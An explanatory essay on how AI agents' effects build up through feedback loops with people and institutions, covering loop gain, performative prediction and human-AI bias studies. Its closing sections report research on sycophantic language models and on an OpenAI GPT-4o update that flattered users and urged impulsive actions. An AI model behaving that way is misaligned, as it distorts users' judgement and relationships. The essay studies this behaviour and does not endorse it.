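# How the effects of AI agents accumulate through people, groups and institutions

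## What does it mean for an AI agent to be coupled with people and institutions?

An AI agent is a computer system that runs on a language model, pursues tasks with some autonomy and has access to tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Consumer chatbots with such tools count as agents. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. People ask agents for advice, have them write documents and let them deal with institutions. Institutions here are organisations and lasting sets of rules that shape what people do, such as a court, a scientific journal or a labour market. Over time people and institutions adjust to agents, and their adjustments change what agents encounter and produce next. Researchers who study the accumulated effects of agents ask when this coupling makes a change too small to notice in one conversation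 grow, last or reach people who never used an agent, and when the change fades.

### Interaction and consequence

An agent is interactive if it adjusts to the replies it gets, and consequential if its output changes something outside the conversation. An agent can have one property without the other. A chatbot that rephrases an explanation of fractions until a pupil understands it is interactive, but it has little effect beyond the pupil. A program that pays every invoice in a folder overnight is consequential, even though it doesn't adjust to anyone's replies.

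An AI agent adjusts to the people and institutions around it at several speeds. Within a conversation, the model's input includes what both sides have written so far, so each reply affects the next output. Between conversations, stored notes or a newly opened web page can also change what the model writes. Developers can retrain the model, but that changes it only from one version to the next, because language models still cannot update their internal weights with every interaction, as Castelle points out in *Is Language Social Action?* (2026). An agent can therefore respond to a changing world from day to day while its model's weights stay the same.

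An AI assistant is more consequential when a person has less left to do before its work changes something at an institution. Suppose a tenant has damp walls, the landlord ignores letters, and the tenant turns to a housing ombudsman, a public body that settles disputes between tenants and landlords without a court. The assistant might only advise, explaining that the ombudsman exists and what it can order, and leave the rest to the tenant. It might draft the complaint for the tenant to read, perhaps change, and send. Or it might act for the tenant by filling in the online form, submitting it and answering the caseworker's questions.

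This scale simplifies one from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* calls an agent's capacity to affect its surroundings its efficacy, and contrasts a financial program that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Its grades, from 0 to 5, combine how much control an agent has with the kind of environment it works in: a simulation, a "mediated" setting in which every effect passes through a human being, or the physical world. An online complaint form fits none of these well, because an agent can use it to add to the official record without going through a person, but the filing has no direct physical effect. For dealings with institutions, it is more useful to ask who takes the last step. The grades also rate one agent at a time, so they miss the combined effect of many people acting on the same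 advice. Ten thousand tenants who do so may affect an ombudsman's work more than one agent that files a complaint unaided.

### One-way influence and two-way coupling

Suppose many tenants use the assistant, which only drafts their complaints. The complaints become longer and better organised, and they cite housing law more often. If the ombudsman handles them just as before, the influence runs one way, because the assistant changes the complaints the ombudsman receives but is not affected in return.

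Now suppose that caseworkers cannot find the dates of the repair requests in four pages of legal argument. The ombudsman replaces the free-text box with a form that allows 300 words and asks for a list of dates. The assistant opens the new form, or a tenant pastes it into the chat, and from then on the assistant asks for dates first and keeps the complaint within 300 words. Tenants begin to keep a log of their repair requests because the assistant always asks for one. Caseworkers, who now receive hundreds of complaints with the same structure, change their routine again.

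That is two-way coupling, in which each side's behaviour changes the other side's later behaviour. The path from draft to form and back to draft is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. A loop is amplifying if it enlarges a change and damping if it shrinks it, depending on how much of the change comes back on each trip. The same loop can amplify one quantity and damp another. Here, the word limit damps the growth in length, while the demand for a dated list may amplify the advantage of having an assistant.

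Nobody retrained a model in this story, and nobody at the ombudsman's office needs to know that the assistant exists. Coupling also doesn't require both sides to adjust equally. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), mixed groups of people and agents interacted over 40 rounds, and the people adjusted their behaviour more than the agents did.

### Four kinds of accumulation

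Accumulation is the growth of an effect beyond one interaction. It comes in four kinds, and the ombudsman case can supply an instance of each:

- Addition of many small effects: each longer complaint costs a caseworker three extra minutes, and twenty thousand of them cost a thousand hours.
- Persistence in memory or records: an exaggerated phrase from a draft enters the case file and colours how officials read every later dispute about the flat.
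- Compounding through a feedback loop: a stricter form drives more tenants to the assistant, whose drafts lead the ombudsman to make the form stricter still.
- Spread to other groups: landlords who face better complaints start to use assistants for their replies.

Different kinds of accumulation need different remedies. More staff can absorb an addition, and correcting the file ends a persistent error, but neither does much about compounding while the loop remains.

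Most documented cases come from older kinds of system. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) collects several. In an example of spread, navigation apps in 2017 sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, where residents could not get out of their driveways, whether or not they used the apps. The paper also describes a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, which shows compounding. Software sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime, the officers report the crimes they find there, and the reports feed the next prediction. After many rounds, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical data. Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction, which lowers the chance of sending officers to a district as crimes discovered there enter the system. Language models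 provide an example of persistence, because the text they generate goes onto the web, and models that developers fine-tune on such text can lose linguistic variety.

Even when the effects of individual users add up, the thousandth user may not add the same amount as the first. In a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues, navigation services could raise travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them crossed a threshold. The evidence is uneven. Leonia is a real event, but the policing and traffic results come from simulations, and none of these cases involves an AI agent that deals with an institution on someone's behalf.

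### Direct, spillover and total effects

Once effects spread, it matters whose use changed whose outcome. The direct effect of agents is the change in a person caused by that person's own use, and the spillover effect is the change caused by other people's use. The total effect is the difference between a population with the agents and the same population without them.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. Suppose 1,000 tenants complain in a year and the ombudsman has staff to investigate 500 complaints. Without assistants, every complaint has a 50 per cent chance of being investigated. Then half of the tenants start to use an assistant, and caseworkers investigate 70 per cent of their complaints because they are tidier and easier to take up. Capacity has not changed, so the chance for everybody else falls to 30 per cent. Given what the others do, using the assistant raises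 a tenant's chance by 40 percentage points, which is the direct effect. The others' use lowers every tenant's chance by 20 points, including that of users, which is the spillover. The average chance across all tenants stays at 50 per cent. A study that compared users with non-users would correctly measure the 40-point difference, but it could not show that tenants as a group had gained nothing.

*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) argues that studying single human–AI interactions in isolation can miss feedback effects and externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on third parties. Even very simple programs can produce these effects. "Sniping" software, long used in online auctions, places a bid at the last moment. According to research that Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review in *Human-machine social systems*, first-time bidders who lose to it become less likely to return to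 another auction, so the software affects people who never ran it, even after the auction ends.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying algorithms somewhat as biologists study animals, by observing them in their surroundings as well as scoring them on benchmarks. They divided research on systems of people and machines into how machines shape people, how people shape machines, and "co-behaviour", where both happen at once. They left open whether small errors in algorithms might compound into effects on a whole society. Laboratory experiments with people and bots already existed, but they found that studies of feedback loops outside the laboratory were missing. In these loops, people use algorithms to make decisions, and the decisions then feed the training of the same algorithms. Their "AI agents" included any algorithm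 that makes decisions, however simple, so their examples are not evidence about language-model agents.

Tsvetkova and colleagues moved the focus from single machines to groups. They assume that humans and machines form one social system, and they count a machine's behaviour as social if it influences the behaviour of others and others influence it in turn, which comes close to two-way coupling. They argue that a mixed group may reach different outcomes from a human group because machines act differently from people, people treat machines differently from how they treat each other, and merely suspecting that machines are present can change how people treat other people. This last effect matters for spillovers because it requires no contact with a machine. Their main cases are trading algorithms and the bots of Twitter, Wikipedia and Reddit.

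Pedreschi and colleagues focus on the feedback loop itself, mainly in recommender systems, the software that suggests posts, products or routes. Users' choices become training data, the trained system shapes their next choices, and the cycle repeats. They complain that the available data typically record users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them, so researchers can follow causes in only one direction. To see both directions, a study would need to record, at every round, what the system recommended, how people reacted and how retraining used those reactions. The ombudsman's loop differs in that it runs through a form the agent reads rather than through training data, so it needs no new training and can repeat as fast as an office can revise its paperwork.

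Later work considers a wider range of things that adapt. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) include the law. Rules on transparency, for example, change what people expect of a machine and so how they adapt to it. Few studies examine these larger arrangements, and much of the literature still looks at one person with one system, as Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*.

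### Does agency belong to the system?

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular settings, rather than a property that a model has to some degree. They divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, compose it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the behaviour, grant a right to it or impose a duty. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research for these elements. All six included control and composition, but only one included any form of accountability.

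They give the example of a person who walks, then drives a car, then sits behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. The person is the same in each case, but who is responsible for an accident changes. They conclude that talk of models with "increasing agency" makes no sense and is convenient for companies because it shifts blame from the developer to an opaque network. They would rather have society license such systems explicitly, as California has done in granting, and also revoking, permission for driverless cars.

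There is good evidence that an AI agent's effect on people depends partly on what they take it to be. A participant in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) said after a month with a chatbot that it had "a mind of its own". An experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which Yasseri and colleagues describe, provides stronger evidence. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. They received true or false information about whether their partner was a human or a bot. Bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but this advantage vanished when players learned that they faced a bot.

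The charge about blame is weaker. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Chan, Salganik and colleagues, is one of the works that Timaite and Castelle criticise for speaking of increasing agency, yet it states that attributing agency to a system shifts no moral responsibility away from humans. Rahwan and colleagues make a comparison with dog bites, for which the owner is responsible even though it is worth studying how dogs behave. In *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, Tsvetkova calls machines actors only in the limited sense that they take in information, make decisions and carry them out, always with a person or company behind them. Timaite and Castelle identify a motive for companies to exploit the language of agency, but they do not measure whether the public or the courts let them. Their argument also does not remove differences between systems. If another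 model is put into the same assistant, with the same tools and the same tenants, the drafts may well change because of something about the model, whatever one calls it.

Even if one accepts the objection, most of the vocabulary is still usable, because it refers to changes that an observer can record without assuming that the assistant has intentions, such as changes in the length of a complaint, the wording of a form or the odds of an investigation. But one would have to give up the idea that a model has a fixed degree of consequence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who do treat agency as a set of properties, already concede much of this when they note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. An assistant can file a complaint only because a company gave it access to the web, a tenant let it proceed and the ombudsman accepts what arrives through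 the form. If the ombudsman stopped accepting submissions from software, the assistant could still draft complaints but not file them, even though the model had not changed.

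## When does a feedback loop amplify an effect, and when does it fade?

A change that goes around a feedback loop comes back larger, smaller or reversed. Loop gain is the share of the change that comes back after going around once. If ten more tenants use the complaint assistant this month, and the ombudsman responds with a stricter form that drives five more to it next month, the gain is 0.5. The gain would be −0.5 if the ten extra users led to five fewer next month, perhaps because the ombudsman opened a telephone line that made the assistant less useful.

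### One loop

Let an outside cause, such as advertising, bring 10 tenants to the assistant every month, on top of whatever the loop returns from the month before. Starting from zero, the number of users follows the rule

next = 10 + g × current

where g is the gain. With g = 0.5 the values run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and settle at 20. With g = −0.5 they run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.7. With g = 1.2 they run 10, 22, 36.4, pass 250 in the tenth month and grow without limit.

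We can find the end point by adding up the monthly pushes. This month's push of 10 counts in full, last month's has gone round the loop once and is multiplied by g, the one before is multiplied by g², and so on. After n months the total is 10 × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹). If S is the sum in brackets, subtracting gS from S leaves 1 − gⁿ, so S = (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g). When g is between −1 and 1, gⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so S approaches 1/(1 − g), which is the multiplier. It is 2 for a gain of 0.5 and two thirds for a gain of −0.5.

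The multiplier also applies to a single push. If the advertising runs for only one month and the loop has a gain of 0.5, the effect fades from 10 users to 5, then 2.5, but the total over all months is again 20. So whether the same loop sustains an effect depends on whether the push continues.

An amplifying feedback loop can still settle. Engineers call amplifying feedback positive and damping feedback negative, but other writers use the same words for good and bad results. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) criticise this ambiguity in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* and prefer to ask whether a system settles. They also write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. That claim is too strong, because the rule above is linear and settles whenever the gain g is between 0 and 1. A damping loop can also be unstable. With g = −1.2, the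 values run 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88, and each correction overshoots by more than the last.

The formula is misleading outside its range. For g = 1.2, it gives an end point of −50, but a system stays at −50 only if it starts exactly there. From any other starting value, it moves away from −50.

When the gain is just below 1, the multiplier is hard to estimate. It is 5 at a gain of 0.8, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, so a researcher who estimates the gain as 0.9, give or take 0.05, can place the multiplier only between about 7 and 20. These loops also settle slowly. The values cover nine tenths of the distance to the end point in 4 rounds at a gain of 0.5 but need 45 at 0.95, and for much of that time an observer could mistake the loop for a runaway one.

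### Two groups that influence each other

Loops also run between groups. Let A stand for a change among tenants and B for a change among landlords, who answer complaints with assistants of their own. Each group keeps 0.5 of its own change from one round to the next and takes on 0.2 of the other's. A constant push of 1 reaches the tenants alone:

next A = 1 + 0.5 × A + 0.2 × B

next B = 0.5 × B + 0.2 × A

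When the values stop changing, the second line gives B = 0.4 × A. Substituting this into the first line gives 0.42 × A = 1, so A ends at about 2.38 and B at about 0.95. Without the link, A would have ended at 2 and B at 0. The landlords change even though nothing outside pushed them, and their reaction raises the tenants' final value by about 0.38.

If the cross-link rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the two groups no longer settle, even though each still has a gain of 0.5 and would settle on its own. After 20 rounds, A is at about 29 and B at about 28, and both keep growing by roughly a tenth per round.

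The pair's eigenvalues show why. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a change is multiplied each round when its proportions across the two groups stay the same. One such change is equal in both groups. Each group keeps 0.5 and receives the cross-link from the other, so the factor is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 with the weak link and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 with the strong one. The other is equal and opposite in the two groups, with a factor of 0.3 with the weak link and −0.1 with the strong one. Any change is a mixture of these two patterns, and a push of 1 on A alone is half of each. With the weak link, each half has its own multiplier, so A ends at 0.5/(1 − 0.7) + 0.5/(1 − 0.3), which is 2.38 again. The pair settles only if every eigenvalue lies between −1 and 1, so it doesn't settle with the strong link, which has an eigenvalue of 1.1.

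Weak links can have the same effect if there are enough of them. For example, six groups might each keep 0.5 of their own change at each step and add 0.1 of the change in each of the other five. An equal change in all six is then multiplied by 1 at each step, so it persists without growing. Adding a seventh group with the same links raises the factor to 1.1, and the change grows. A researcher who studied one group while the others did not change would measure a factor of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that the change would fade across the whole system.

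### Retraining as a feedback loop

Economists studied predictions that change their own targets long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast must invalidate itself because people act on it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps, then at least one forecast will come true after publication, because the curve of outcomes must cross the line where the two are equal. But a forecaster who keeps correcting past errors may never reach that forecast, just as the rule with g = 1.2 never reaches −50.

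Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is at high risk of default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts death, the patient may die and the record will confirm the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. Retraining the model on prevented readmissions teaches it to underestimate the risk for similar patients who get no follow-up.

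The framework needs a few definitions. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of people's features and outcomes that results once an institution uses that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. Performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

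PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

In ordinary retraining, an institution collects data under its current model θₜ and chooses the parameters that would have done best on them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

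The model that retraining settles on can differ from the optimal one, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time if the model predicts 50 per cent, and each point added to the prediction raises the true chance by 0.2 points. Retraining moves the prediction from 50 to 60, 62 and 62.4 per cent, and it settles at 62.5, where it matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 66.7 per cent, although the true chance is then only 63.3. Its prediction is too high, but its squared error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

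Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to current conditions, from steering, which moves people towards conditions that suit the model. A firm's performative power is how far it can steer people. They compare a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model, to an echo chamber, since the data there never contradict the model. A stable point can be a bad outcome, and Fybish and Susnjak note that retraining may even settle where performative risk (the model's expected error on the data its own use produces) is highest.

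Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn the old distribution into the new.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
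- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. A sharply curved bowl has a well-defined bottom, which moves little when something tilts the bowl.

In one trip round the loop, a unit change in the model moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ, which moves the best-fitting parameters by at most εβ/γ. That ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if it is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks at least as fast as (εβ/γ)ᵏ over k rounds. The stable model is then also close to the optimal one if the loss is not too sensitive to changes in the data.

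The rule "10 + g × current" is the special case in which the model is a single number θ, the outcome is 10 + gθ, and the loss is the squared error (outcome − θ)². The best fit to the latest data is the latest outcome, so retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = 10 + gθₜ. For squared error, β equals γ and the sensitivity is |g|, so the condition becomes −1 < g < 1. The stable model is 10/(1 − g). Perdomo and colleagues use the same example, with 1 in place of 10, to prove that retraining can fail once the ratio reaches 1. Because sensitivity has no sign, their condition shows whether a loop settles but not whether it amplifies or damps as it does so.

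They also ran a simulation with 18,357 real credit records, in which loan applicants changed three of their ten features, according to a formula, in response to a simple credit-scoring classifier. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. A variant that takes one small training step per round also settled under weak responses, even though none of the response strengths they tried met the condition under which they had proved it would settle. A loop that exceeds the proven limits may therefore still settle.

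Later work keeps 1 as the threshold but covers more cases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows that if outcomes respond to predictions in the form "constant plus a multiple of the current prediction", retraining by least squares follows a rule of the same form, even when the model changes people's features in arbitrary ways. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the study of stability to several learners at once and to populations with memory. The older proofs are of little help above 1, so *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies strong effects.

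Neural networks, including language models, rarely have a loss that is strongly convex in their parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes two partial ways around this. Researchers can accept a model that is only nearly stable, or they can state the conditions in terms of the model's outputs, because networks satisfy those conditions more easily.

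The larger gap is the lack of real-world evidence. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another in the real world, which would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments instead add an assumed human response to an existing dataset. The convergence theorem does not apply directly to the ombudsman's loop, because officials who redesign a form are not minimising a loss function. The arithmetic of gain still applies, if someone can measure the gain.

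### Which part of the system changes

A distribution map groups together all the ways a model can alter its own data. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and found five kinds of feedback loop, which they distinguish by the part of an automated decision system that the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers give up a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
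| Individual | A person's real attributes | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinion |
| Feature | The attributes on record | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes default likelier |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to |

Several loops can run at once. Those that change individuals or features also have an adversarial form, in which people deliberately respond to get a better decision. A student who learns more mathematics because a college requires it has changed a real attribute, while one who only practises the entrance test has changed a feature, the test score. The assistant that words a tenant's complaint more persuasively also changes a feature, in this case the written description of the damp flat.

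The kind of feedback loop affects whether an error grows. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In the version with a sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the version with a feature loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest, but each recommendation provided new evidence of what users liked, and the error almost disappeared.

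### Where linear models fail

A single gain describes a system only if doubling a change always doubles what comes back, on the same schedule. Delays break the second condition. For example, the ombudsman might have 100 more open complaints than it wants, and each month move enough staff to remove 80 per cent of the excess. With current figures, the excess falls from 100 to 20 and then to 4. If managers work from figures that are two months old, they keep correcting a problem they have already solved. The excess falls from 100 to 20, then to −60, −140 and −156, where negative numbers mean fewer open complaints than the ombudsman wants. It then climbs to 215, and each swing is larger than the last.

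Responding gradually is different from responding to an old figure, and it can help. If a system makes only half of its adjustment each round, a gain of −1.2 becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the overshooting dies out. A gain of 1.2 becomes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the effect still grows, but more slowly. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses a mathematical model of overshooting in which several forecasters influence the same outcome, and each forecast pushes it in the opposite direction. If the forecasters revise their forecasts cautiously enough, the system settles. But for any fixed pace of revision, a large enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start make later values unpredictable. Adding forecasters can therefore destabilise a system that was stable with only a few.

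The basic theory of retraining assumes that people have fully adjusted to the model before the next round. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to a navigation service within hours, whereas borrowers may take years to learn how a bank's model treats them. Brown and colleagues extend the theory to cases where today's data depend on yesterday's data as well as on the model. Retraining still converges in these cases if the data respond weakly enough to the two combined.

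Thresholds can also make a feedback loop oscillate or drive users apart, and an average gain would hide both effects. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. In the recommender simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users whose interest is just above a cut-off see an item and come to like it more, while those just below lose interest, so a small initial difference becomes a large one.

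Saturation works in the opposite direction, because a growing effect eventually runs out of people to reach. Take the loop with gain 1.2 again, but let the gain fall as a pool of 1,000 tenants fills up:

next = 10 + 1.2 × current × (1 − current/1,000)

With a ceiling, the first values are 10, 21.9 and 35.7, compared with 10, 22 and 36.4 without one, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart from early data. But with the ceiling, the number of users settles at about 207, where each pass through the loop shrinks a small further change to 0.7 of its size. So early growth alone is not enough to tell whether an effect will stay modest or spread to everyone.

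People and institutions can also change the gain. In the credit simulation, applicants weigh the benefit of a better score against the cost of changing their records, and sensitivity is inversely proportional to that cost. If an AI agent halved the cost, sensitivity would double. A ratio εβ/γ of 0.6 would rise to 1.2, outside the range where theory guarantees that the loop settles, even though the bank still trained its model the same way. The bank might respond by ignoring the features that had become easy to change, which would lower the gain again. Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that the same model always induces the same data, so it can describe applicants who respond strategically by a fixed rule, but not applicants or banks that replace the rule.

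## How do people and AI systems change each other through repeated use?

In a feedback loop between one person and one AI system, the system's output changes what the person believes or does, and what the person then writes, rates or saves changes the system's later output. To estimate the loop gain, a researcher would have to measure both effects in the same people, with the same system, for long enough to see whether a change grows or fades. Most experiments measure only the system's effect on the person, and many used systems far simpler than an AI agent.

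### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the most direct laboratory test. Its experiments had 1,401 participants and used an image classifier, hand-written algorithms and an image generator, but no chatbot or agent.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the arrays were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on these 5,000 judgements. On 300 new arrays, again split evenly, the classifier answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, a bias of 15 percentage points compared with 3 for people.

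Noise in the human judgements seems to explain the increase. When people's answers are erratic, a picture is a poor guide to which answer somebody gave, so a classifier scores better if it favours the more common answer. In the extreme case, the labels are random, with 53 per cent of them "more sad". A classifier that always answers "more sad" is then right 53 per cent of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as people do is right only 50.2 per cent (0.53² + 0.47²). Glickman and Sharot trained a classifier on labels of this kind, and it answered "more sad" every time. When they used correct labels and switched 3 per cent of them, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points.

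Next, 50 new people did the task alone and then alongside the biased classifier. On each of 300 trials with the classifier, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own, which they did in 33 per cent of disagreements. More importantly, they learned the classifier's bias and applied it in their first answers, which they gave before seeing its answer to the same array. Working alone, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the classifier, the share of first answers that were "more sad" averaged 56 per cent, rising from 51 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61 per cent in the last.

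Human partners did not have this effect. People who studied the first group's answers went on to choose "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from that group's share, and 50 others who worked with their answers stayed near 51 per cent. Because these human partners were less biased than the classifier, Glickman and Sharot also ran two versions in which they misled participants about the source. When they presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the share of "more sad" reached only 55 per cent by the last block, and it reached the same level when they presented people's answers as an AI's. The classifier's stronger bias and the belief that a machine was answering therefore both contributed to the effect.

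A 3-point bias in one group of people led to a bias of about 6 points in another, or 11 by the last block. That would be a loop gain of 2 or more, but the experiment covers only one trip round the loop, because nobody retrained the classifier on the second group's judgements. The bias also could not keep doubling, since no share can exceed 100 per cent. People who worked without a partner also corrected themselves, and in the first group the share of "more sad" answers fell from 57 per cent in the first block to 52 per cent in the later ones.

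The second experiment tested whether people also learn from accurate systems. 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and after each estimate they saw the output of one of three simple algorithms. The first was always correct, the second added random noise to the correct answer, and the third overestimated by about 25 points. During 30 trials with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 beforehand. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects grew over time in follow-up groups that worked with a single algorithm for five blocks. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the influence was equally large, so they were unlikely to guard against the bias they were learning.

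In the third experiment, Glickman and Sharot used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the images showed white men. Participants saw six faces that differed in race and gender and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before viewing the generated images and 38 per cent afterwards. The share did not rise in a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long any of these effects last.

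### Flattering answers

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

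Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, and fixed their analyses in advance. Participants received either sycophantic replies about a dispute or replies that disapproved of the user's behaviour. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much sycophancy changed these ratings.

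| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute of their own | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to ordinary use, but a single eight-turn conversation still moved people's view of their own conduct by a full point. Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly changed these judgements. People trusted a reply less if they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. That preference could create a feedback loop, because it gives people a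 reason to return and developers a reason to keep the flattery.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. Criticism alone might make people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the disapproving replies. But Cheng and colleagues had left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.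 If participants in the Ibrahim and Hafner experiment did the same, both groups received some affirmation.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few randomised trials of repeated use. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group came 0.37 points closer, on a 7-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with others as before. Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

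The trial provides more evidence that effects persist than that they compound. The shift in whom people would ask for advice appeared early and then lasted, and people's certainty in their own views did not grow from session to session. Only their feeling that the chatbot understood them kept growing, and it grew faster in the sycophantic group. The researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot could not have retained anything about the person between sessions, and the growth must have come from a change in the person.

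### Three routes from the person to the system

A person can change a chatbot's output within a conversation, through stored memory, or through training. These routes differ in how long the change lasts and how many people it affects.

If a user writes as though a doubtful theory were settled, that assumption becomes part of the text the model continues. The effect on the conversation is immediate, but it disappears when the user opens a new chat, unless something has been saved.

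Memory can make a change outlast the conversation. For example, a stored note that the user's brother is manipulative could influence advice about a family dinner months later. There is little evidence on this effect. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Training changes the model itself, and so affects people who never gave any feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in such updates the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this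 and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

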